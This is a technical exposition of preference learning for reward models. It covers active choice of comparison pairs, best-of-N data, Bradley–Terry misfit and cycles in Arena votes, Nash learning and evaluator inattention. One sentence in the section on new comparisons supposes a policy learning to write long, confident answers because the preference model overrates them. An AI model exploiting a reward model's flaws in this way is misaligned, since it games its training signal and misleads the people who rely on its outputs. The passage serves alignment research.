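In simulations with ten items, Heckel's algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two algorithms that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win probabilities were close to 1. When the team replaced a fraction of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random numbers, the other two algorithms needed many more comparisons and often gave the wrong answer, while Heckel's algorithm remained reliable.

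This result is about ordering a fixed list. A preference model still needs assumptions about features to score new responses.

### Rules for choosing a preference model's training pairs

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can mean that the model has learned that two responses are equally good, or that it has no relevant data. More labels help much less in the first case.

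An ensemble can separate the two cases. The developer trains several models with different random starting weights, or several small networks on top of one language model. If they all predict 50%, the pair is probably a tie. If some predict 10% and others 90%, the training data are not enough to determine which response is preferred. However, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports no significant improvement from using ensemble disagreement to choose human comparisons of summaries. Tests on artificial data suggested that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for this purpose.

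Optimal design chooses pairs directly from their features. Each label adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the Fisher information matrix, where $z$ is now the vector of feature differences. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. In the earlier example with 990 pairs that differed in correctness and ten that differed in length, one more pair of the first kind raises the determinant by 0.1%, compared with 10% for one more of the second kind. A G-optimal design instead minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's score difference.

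Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these designs waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose a developer has the following estimates for three pairs.

| Pair | Estimated score difference | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

The widest-interval rule picks the first pair, even though its order is no longer in doubt. Uncertainty sampling picks the third, because its estimate is closest to zero. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the second, because its interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero.

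They also give an example with $d$ independent features in which all the weights are 1 except one small weight, $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every sign right, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200. These counts are for ordering every pair correctly, however close the two responses are. A developer who only wants a good policy loses little by getting a near-tie wrong, and might prefer to use the labels elsewhere.

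### How many labels selection has saved

Label savings reported in 2026 range from none to more than 90%. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained Gemma language models with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched a standard method that used 200,000. This tenfold saving can't be credited to the choice of pairs alone, because the team also updated both the preference model and the policy as labels arrived, and added a small positive term to each reinforcement signal. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

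In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of pair choice more cleanly. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble estimated each response's score and its uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two responses. An AI judge then rated both, and the one with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred. They used the dataset from each selection rule to train a policy by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a preference model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

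| How the rule chose the pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Preference model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

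The team treats differences of less than 0.8 points for policies, or 2 points for preference models, as noise.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large expected gaps did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Selection reduced the data needed for preference models much less, since they took about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset. Random selection was also competitive for preference models, probably because they need variety more than wide gaps. Always pairing a large model's response with a small model's produced the best policy but by far the worst preference model.

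Two dueling bandit methods did worse than random choice in both tests. They found good responses, as they were designed to, but then compared two strong responses with each other, and the resulting labels gave little guidance for training.

These savings apply to labels, not to total cost, since the method needs 30 responses for every prompt. The responses came from models ranging from very small to large, so pairs with wide gaps were easy to find.

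In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for choosing pairs when the current policy writes all the candidates. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest estimated score gap. With the same number of labels, it gave no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Responses from a single policy may differ too little in quality for choosing wide gaps to help.

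The rule did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, choosing pairs at random lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. With the selection rule, average accuracy barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. Oh's team tested only one selection rule, used AI judges, and trained models with at most 7 billion parameters.

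Zhao and Jun report steadier but less dramatic results. They trained a linear layer on a fixed version of Gemma 2, labelling 50 pairs from Anthropic's dataset at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule gave higher accuracy than random choice and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. They do not say how many labels their rule saved.

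Selecting pairs by a rule is therefore most promising when labels are expensive, candidate responses vary widely, and the developer has tested the rule against random choice on the same task. A rule that speeds up policy training may do little for a preference model, or even harm it.

### Pairs built from the best of N responses

Many developers generate $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one of the others. People often expect a larger $N$ to give better data because the chosen response is better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* shows that $N$ also changes the score the model learns.

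The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same source. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the source's responses that are no better than $y$. If the source rarely repeats a response, the best-fitting score is approximately

$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

This score puts responses in the right order, but depends only on each response's rank within the source. A response at the 90th percentile gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the median response. The difference between its score and the median response's score is 0.59 when $N=2$ and 8.8 when $N=16$, so the predicted chance that it wins rises from 64% to more than 99.9%, even though the evaluators' opinions of the two responses are the same in both cases. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of $N$, the score becomes $(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}$,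 which also spreads out the scores of the worst responses.

In practice, both responses usually come from the same set of $N$, so the chosen one is always better according to the judge. A sufficiently flexible model then has no finite optimal scores. The paper proves that if scores are kept within a fixed limit, the learned scores approach the ones given above as $N$ grows.

Margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. But connectivity falls, because the chosen response is nearly always close to the top. With separately drawn rejected responses, one pair in eight compares two responses from the lower half of the source when $N=2$, but only one in 131,072 does when $N=16$. A model trained on such data has almost no direct evidence about how to order mediocre responses.

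In the paper's simulations, a larger $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, $N=2$ was at least as accurate, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than $N=8$. On responses to UltraFeedback prompts, $N=2$ caught up with larger values as the dataset grew but never overtook them. The paper suggests that connectivity may matter less there because the test pairs did not cover all responses evenly.

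The authors recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are cheap, but they count each finished pair as one label. Finding the best of 16 responses by a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ that matched 8,192 pairs with $N=2$ would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, and twice as many responses as the $N=2$ pairs. A large $N$ saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

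Changing the source of the responses can help with particular distinctions. Because the score depends on rank, adding responses that fall between two others in quality widens the gap between their scores. In a safety test, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, probably because the important distinction was between harmful and acceptable answers. Adding high-scoring responses made accuracy substantially worse.

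### New comparisons for each new policy

As training moves a policy away from the responses in the original comparisons, new labels on its current responses are evidence of whether people like them. If the policy has learned to write long, confident answers because the preference model overrates them, evaluators can compare pairs of these answers and reject the bad ones, and the next preference model can then correct the mistake.

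In an early example, Bai's team at Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first stage produced about 44,000 comparisons of responses from its initial models. The second added 52,000, using models that generated several responses and kept the one the team's first preference model scored highest. The third added 22,000 during five weeks of regular retraining. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so the team offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied. In a test with equal amounts of training data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on a mixture of data from all three stages to one trained only on data from the first.

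Current methods can shorten the cycle from a week to a single training step. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a loop in which the latest policy generates pairs of responses, a selection rule ranks them, a judge labels the highest-ranked pairs, and the policy trains on the results. Online methods like those Oh and colleagues tested also generate new candidates at every step. Such short cycles are practical with AI judges, but developers who buy human labels usually work in batches. Many public datasets still use responses from a fixed pool of other models.

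Responses sampled from the current policy may lack variety. If the policy never writes a certain kind of good answer, evaluators can't choose it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises existing online methods for this and proposes deliberately encouraging new and diverse responses.

### How adaptive choice changes the statistics

A developer can use earlier labels to choose pairs and still use the same loss, provided the choice depends only on data already recorded. But the estimates no longer behave as the standard formulas predict. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the developer compares them once, then a second time only if A loses. A's share of wins is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time. Its average is 62.5%, although A's true chance of winning each comparison is 50%.

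One solution is a confidence interval that holds in every round at once, so that the developer can check the results and change course at any time. Heckel's safety margin has this property, which requires a wider margin, and the $\log(1.12\,t)$ term partly accounts for the extra width. Another solution is to collect fresh labels at the end. The theorem that Zhao and Jun use for their main algorithm requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels used in the final fit. The algorithm therefore has evaluators label all the selected pairs again and fits the final model to the new labels alone, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed. Their simpler rule, which they tested on Anthropic's dataset, skips this step, so the theorem doesn't cover its final estimate.

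Test pairs should still be a random sample, because accuracy on selected pairs will look too high if the selection rule favours wide gaps between responses and too low if it favours near-ties.

Collecting more labels on the selected pairs reduces random error, but the choice of pairs can still affect which scores the model converges to. The loss gives the most weight to the pairs that evaluators compare most often, and this weighting changes the result when no single set of scores fits all their judgements.

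## What does the model converge to when no single score fits the judgements?

If people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores still converge as comparisons accumulate. They converge to the values whose predictions are closest to people's choices, averaged over the pairs that evaluators compared. Those values can rank one response above another even when most people prefer the second, and more comparisons of the same kind will not correct the order.

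### Transitive and cyclic preferences

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, her preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Labels vary from one judgement to the next, so statisticians define transitivity with probabilities. Weak transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of those first two rates. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because the first two rates determine the third exactly. In the earlier three-response example, where A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 84% of the time. If A beats C only 75% of the time, the preferences are transitive in both senses,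 but no set of scores fits them.

One person's judgements can form a cycle. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter.

Cycles can also arise in a group whose members are all consistent. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) give an example in which three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

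### The cycle test

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states an exact test. Write $\ell_{ij}$ for the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$. On a connected comparison graph, a set of scores fits every win probability if and only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. For three items, this means

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.$$

In the example with win rates of 70%, 70% and 75%, the sum is $0.85 + 0.85 - 1.10 = 0.60$, so no scores fit all three rates.

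If scores exist, the log-odds around a cycle sum to $(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can give one item a score of zero and score every other item by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that leads to it. Two different chains between the same items form a cycle, so both give the same score.

The test needs data with cycles in the comparison graph. A connected graph with $n$ items and $m$ links has $m - n + 1$ independent cycles, so a chain has none, and some set of scores will fit whatever win rates it has. Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt and therefore no cycles. Pairs taken from a single labeller's ranking don't help, because a ranking is always transitive. To test one prompt, a developer would need many separate judgements of every pairing among at least three responses. Even with 100 comparisons per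 pair, the sum in the example would have a standard error of 0.39, too large to distinguish 0.60 from zero.

### A condition on how the pairs arise

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on the data rather than the win rates. If, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution and the rejected response comes independently from another, then a single score per response fits the win rates exactly. As in their analysis of connectivity, that score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's share of chosen responses to its share of rejected ones.

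| Response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.92 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |

Here a pair with A chosen and B rejected has probability $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, and the reverse has probability $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The odds that A beats B are therefore 2.5. The same calculation gives odds of 2.5 for B against C and 6.25 for A against C, which is $2.5 \times 2.5$, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

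A developer can meet this condition by drawing good and bad responses from two separate generators. The condition fails if someone writes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two then share most of their text. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit such data.

The model can still be right when the dataset fails the condition, though. By the converse of their theorem, if some scores fit the win probabilities, then some dataset with independent responses would have the same win probabilities, but the actual dataset may be different. Suppose a policy writes two responses and an evaluator chooses between them exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the rejected response is excellent, the chosen one is probably excellent too, so the two are not independent.

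### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Misspecification is the situation in which no setting of the fitted model can reproduce the true preference probabilities. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ beats $j$, $q_{ij}$ the probability that the scores predict, and $\rho_{ij}$ the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the usual loss equals

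$$\text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\left[\,p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcomes of one comparison, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Training therefore minimizes the average KL divergence of the Bradley–Terry model from people's actual choices, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. Mathematicians call this a KL projection. If some set of scores fits perfectly, the projection recovers it.

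When each item has its own score, the fitted scores give each item an expected number of wins equal to its actual number, even if they predict individual pairs wrongly.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They started from win probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model, then altered them so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. The table shows the error of a model trained on each version. Score error is the root-mean-square distance from the scores of the closest Bradley–Terry model, and probability error is the average error in the predicted win rates, in percentage points.

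| Comparisons | Score error, scores can fit | Score error, no scores fit | Probability error, scores can fit | Probability error, no scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The score error falls at about the same rate in both cases. The probability error stays much higher when no scores fit, because part of it comes from the model's form and more data can't remove that part. The experiment confirms which scores the model converges to, but it doesn't show that those scores are good ones. The test was designed so that the closest scores were the original true scores, which isn't guaranteed with real data.

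### A wrong order although every majority is right

Xing gives an example in which the scores that best fit the judgements are in the wrong order. Three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators notice some differences more easily than others, so their log-odds don't match the true differences. The log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. In every pair, the better response wins more than half the time.

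When the log-odds are small, the KL divergence for a pair is close to one eighth of the squared error in its log-odds, so the fit becomes a least-squares problem. With equally many comparisons of each pair and $s_C$ set to zero, the scores minimise

$$(s_A - s_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (s_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (s_B - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations, $2s_A - s_B = 2\varepsilon$ and $2s_B - s_A = 4\varepsilon$. The solution is $s_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $s_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, which puts B above A.

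The same thing happens at moderate values of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the exact fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Result | Actual frequency | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 47% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |
| B beats C | 88% | 75% |

If each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 60 times against B and 60 times against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 times against A but 88 times against C, for a total of 128. The fit has to match these totals, so it gives B the higher score even though A wins most of their direct comparisons.

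The answer also depends on which pairs evaluators compare. The next table keeps the same preferences and changes only the choice of pairs.

| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When evaluators compare only two of the three pairs, the comparison graph has no cycle, so the scores reproduce every observed win rate exactly and nothing in the data indicates a problem. When they compare all three pairs, A returns to first place if they compare A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other two pairs.

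### A minority that changes the winner

Disagreement between people can have the same effect. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three responses as A, B, C and 40% rank them as B, C, A. Each evaluator is consistent, and the majority preferences contain no cycle, since A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B always beats C.

| Response | Win rates against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
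|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% and 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% and 0% | 0.2 | 0 |

B comes first, although most people prefer A to B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result for labels that depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the preference model, such as who gave the label or which instructions they followed. Given unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair and a separate score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rates. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

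This is again because predicted wins match actual wins. If A's fitted score were at least as high as B's, the model would predict at least as many wins for A as for B. B actually has more wins, so its score must be higher. If evaluators compare some pairs more often than others, the order can differ from the Borda count. In this example, A comes first if they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

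B may be the right winner, since everybody ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But the Borda count has two properties that a developer may not want.

The winner can depend on responses that nobody would choose. Without C in the data, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Adding C puts B first, even though C is nobody's favourite and both groups prefer B to C. The developer decides which responses to generate, and so can change the winner even when people's opinions stay the same.

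Evaluators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who favour A claimed to rank B last, A would win with an average win rate of 0.6, against 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B.

The Borda count can also rank responses differently from their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, a response was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a hidden variable. Response 1 had the highest average value but won only 55% of its comparisons, while response 0.79 won 89%. The fitted scores followed the win rates closely, not the average values.

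Hidden context does not cause this harm when it affects all responses in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted model ranks responses by their average value if the variation around each average is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Ordinary random errors of judgement might meet this requirement, but a lasting split between two groups with different tastes would not.

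### Evidence of cycles in Arena votes

Xing tested whether any single set of scores could explain people's votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The public dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the total, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 15,001 votes across 32 models and 74 pairs, which gives 43 independent cycles.

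The test splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder, the cyclic part. Each part's size is the sum of its squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total.

Sampling error alone creates some cyclic share, because observed win rates never match the true ones exactly. To measure this, Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, and repeated the calculation on each. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one set in twenty. The cyclic share in the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008), so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

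The misfit is small, however. Using the best set of scores instead of the observed win rates loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. In a close contest, the corrected figure corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate. In the example where B overtakes A, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the loss is 0.060 bits, about 45 times the corrected figure. A misfit as small as Arena's could still change the order of two models that are nearly level.

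The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. Xing suggests that the ties diluted the signal. Dropping them may also have contributed to it, because under the Rao–Kupper model of ties, score differences no longer add up exactly once ties are discarded. No individual cycle of three models stood out, given the number to check.

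The votes combine many prompts and many people, so a cyclic part could come from differences between prompts or voters, even if each voter were consistent on each prompt. The test rejects the hypothesis that a single score per model fits this dataset, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

A preference model can avoid the problem by taking both responses as input and predicting the winner directly. It can then represent any pattern of preferences, but ranking 64 responses takes 2,016 predictions, one for each pair, instead of 64 scores.

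The general preference model is cheaper. It gives each response a short list of numbers and calculates the log-odds from the two lists. With two numbers per response, $a$ and $b$, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ can be

$$a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If $(a, b)$ are instead three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time, so the three form a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports tests of this model on data built to contain such cycles. A single score can order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly.

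*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cyclic formula can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per response, a response can beat only those less than half a turn ahead of it on the circle, and the three responses in the cycle are evenly spaced, so they don't fit into half a turn. Longer lists of numbers solve this case, but the paper proves that for any fixed length, there is a cycle in which no outside response can beat every member. A hybrid fixes this by adding an ordinary score difference to the cyclic formula, so that a clearly better response can have a high score.

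They trained all three kinds of model on the same public comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General, two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General, four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid, score plus two numbers | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid, score plus four numbers | 57.1% | 70.7% |

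The general model was no better than a single score overall, but the best hybrid gained 1.7 points on the smaller language model and 0.9 on the larger. These gains are hard to distinguish from noise, because removing individual features of the hybrid sometimes raised its average by as much as 0.6 points. The benchmark also labels some answers correct and others incorrect, so representing cycles does little to raise a model's score.

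The difference was larger for policies. With preference models built on Gemma, a policy trained with the hybrid won 46.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained with a single score. But Huang and colleagues also changed the training procedure for the hybrid, and language models judged the contests.

### Policies trained without a score

A model of pairwise preferences doesn't determine a best response when the preferences form a cycle, because every response loses to another. Nash learning from human feedback therefore looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three annotators whose preferences form a cycle, that policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each.

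Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would choose A in both of the earlier reversals, because A beats each other response more than half the time. When people disagree, this amounts to majority rule, so the 40% who rank A last would get A every time.

The method takes more computation to train. The policy's target depends on its opponent, which changes during training. Koriyama and Liang explain that making the latest policy converge, rather than the average of all policies so far, typically requires an extra penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Each step must then sample from a blend of the previous and starting policies, which is hard to do exactly with language models. They also consider the objective too pessimistic for some uses, since it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent.

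Their alternative is a Markov chain, a process in which each response depends only on the one before it.

1. Start with a response $x$ from the original policy.
2. Draw a new response $y$ with probability proportional to its probability under the original policy, multiplied by $e^{U(x,y)}$, where $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$.
3. Repeat from the new response.

The final policy produces each response as often as the chain visits it in the long run. The idea comes from methods such as Rank Centrality, which use a random walk to rank a fixed list. The chain converges quickly when preferences are nearly transitive, and it needs no extra penalty. However, the developer has to build a sampler that takes one response and generates another that people are likely to prefer.

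A user could also run the chain until a response satisfies them. In the example with three annotators, someone waiting for their favourite response needs, on average, three independent samples from the Nash policy but only two steps of a chain that always moves to the response the majority prefers. This is a weak argument for the chain, since random draws without repeats would also take two steps on average. The numerical comparison of the chain with Nash learning uses 20 possible outcomes, not a language model.

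### Modelling disagreement directly

If cycles and reversals come from groups with different tastes, a developer could fit a mixture, with separate scores for each group. A mixture of two groups would describe the 60–40 example exactly. But Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the groups in general, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, every pair among three responses would split 50–50 if half the people ranked them A, B, C and half C, B, A, but also if all six possible rankings were equally common. Even after identifying the groups, the developer would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

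Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less demanding method that doesn't need the groups. The model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people would disagree about the response. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

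| Preference model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, compared by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, compared by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that score well under one set of labels and badly under the other. Predicting a range made the results worse when the model compared only the averages. This cautious rule suits safety, but it would also penalise a good answer that was controversial.

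### The case for keeping one score

Each alternative takes more resources, and the measured benefit is small so far. Koriyama and Liang give a theoretical reason to expect a small benefit. If log-odds add up exactly, Nash learning, the Markov chain and ordinary training on a single score all lead to the same policy. If they nearly add up, Nash learning and the Markov chain stay close to the single-score policy and even closer to each other. The first step of either method is approximately the same as training on a single score, where the score is each response's average advantage over the original policy's responses. Most of the correction for cycles comes in the second step.

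This defence depends on the misfit being small where it matters, but the Arena result averages over all kinds of prompts. If most prompts have an agreed best answer and a few divide people sharply, the average misfit will be low even though the scores are badly wrong on those few. Preference datasets with one pair per prompt can't rule this out. A developer could check by choosing prompts likely to divide people, having many evaluators judge every pairing of three or four responses to each prompt, and recording who gave each label.

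## What can comparisons not reveal, however many are collected?

A quantity is identifiable if different values always lead to different label probabilities, so that enough labels will determine it. If two explanations predict the same probabilities for every pair, any set of labels is equally likely under both, so collecting more can't show which is right. The additive constant in the scores is a harmless example, because no prediction depends on it. A more important example is an even split between evaluators. The two answers may be equally good, people may have opposite tastes, or one answer may contain a serious error that hardly anybody noticed.

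### Differences that evaluators miss

Xing models the last possibility by writing the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = b_{ij} + a_{ij}(s_i - s_j).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score an evaluator would give response $i$ after considering everything relevant. The attention $a_{ij}$ is zero or positive and measures how strongly the true difference in scores affects the choice. The default bias $b_{ij}$ covers anything else that pushes evaluators towards $i$, such as its format or its position on the screen. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets attention to one and bias to zero for every pair.

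The formula simplifies an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In the standard version, attention is one divided by the effort needed to get information, so making a fact twice as hard to check halves its effect on the log-odds.

Suppose one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, which makes it 3 points worse, but the error is hard to spot, so attention is only 0.05. The log-odds of preferring the safe answer are 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so it wins 54% of the time. Two jokes that differ by 0.15 points, with attention of 1, also split 54% to 46%, so a preference model learns the same small gap in both cases.

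Low attention also changes which labels are useful. The information in a label about the true difference is $a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that $i$ wins. This is at most 0.0025 with attention of 0.1, compared with 0.25 with full attention. A selection rule that looks for pairs near 50% could therefore use up its comparisons on pairs that evaluators can't judge.

### Many explanations for the same labels

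If A beats B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41. All of the following explanations fit exactly.

| Explanation | True difference, A minus B | Attention | Bias towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The two are equally good | 0 | Any | 0.41 |
| B is better, but A looks more appealing | −2 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

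Xing proves that the same is true of any set of compared pairs. For any choice of scores and attention levels, setting each pair's bias to the observed log-odds minus attention times the score difference reproduces every win rate. A larger neural network can't remove this ambiguity. A Bayesian prior can favour one explanation, but the labels provide no evidence for that choice.

If there is no default bias and A wins most of its comparisons with B, A must be better, but the size of the difference is still unknown. Any scores that agree with every majority will fit the data if each pair's attention equals its log-odds divided by its score difference. If the comparisons split evenly, either option could still be better.

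If attention is also the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the true scores multiplied by that shared attention, so the order and the relative sizes of the gaps are right. But the assumption of equal attention is hard to defend for text, since a spelling mistake is much easier to notice than a false citation. Unequal attention also put the responses in the wrong order in Xing's earlier example.

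### The cost of low attention

Even when labels can eventually reveal which response is better, low attention makes them expensive. Suppose there is no default bias, the developer knows the attention level $a$, and A is either $\delta$ points better than B or $\delta$ points worse. Xing proves that any method whose chance of a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$ in both cases needs at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{a\delta\,\tanh(a\delta/2)} \;\ge\; \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{a^2\delta^2}$$

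independent labels. For a difference of one point and a 5% chance of error, the simpler bound on the right is $3.24/a^2$. The table uses the tighter one and compares it with the number of labels that a simple majority vote needs.

| Attention | How often the better response wins | Lower bound | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | About 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 32,401 | About 108,000 |

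Each tenfold drop in attention multiplies the required number of labels by about a hundred. At zero attention, no number is enough.

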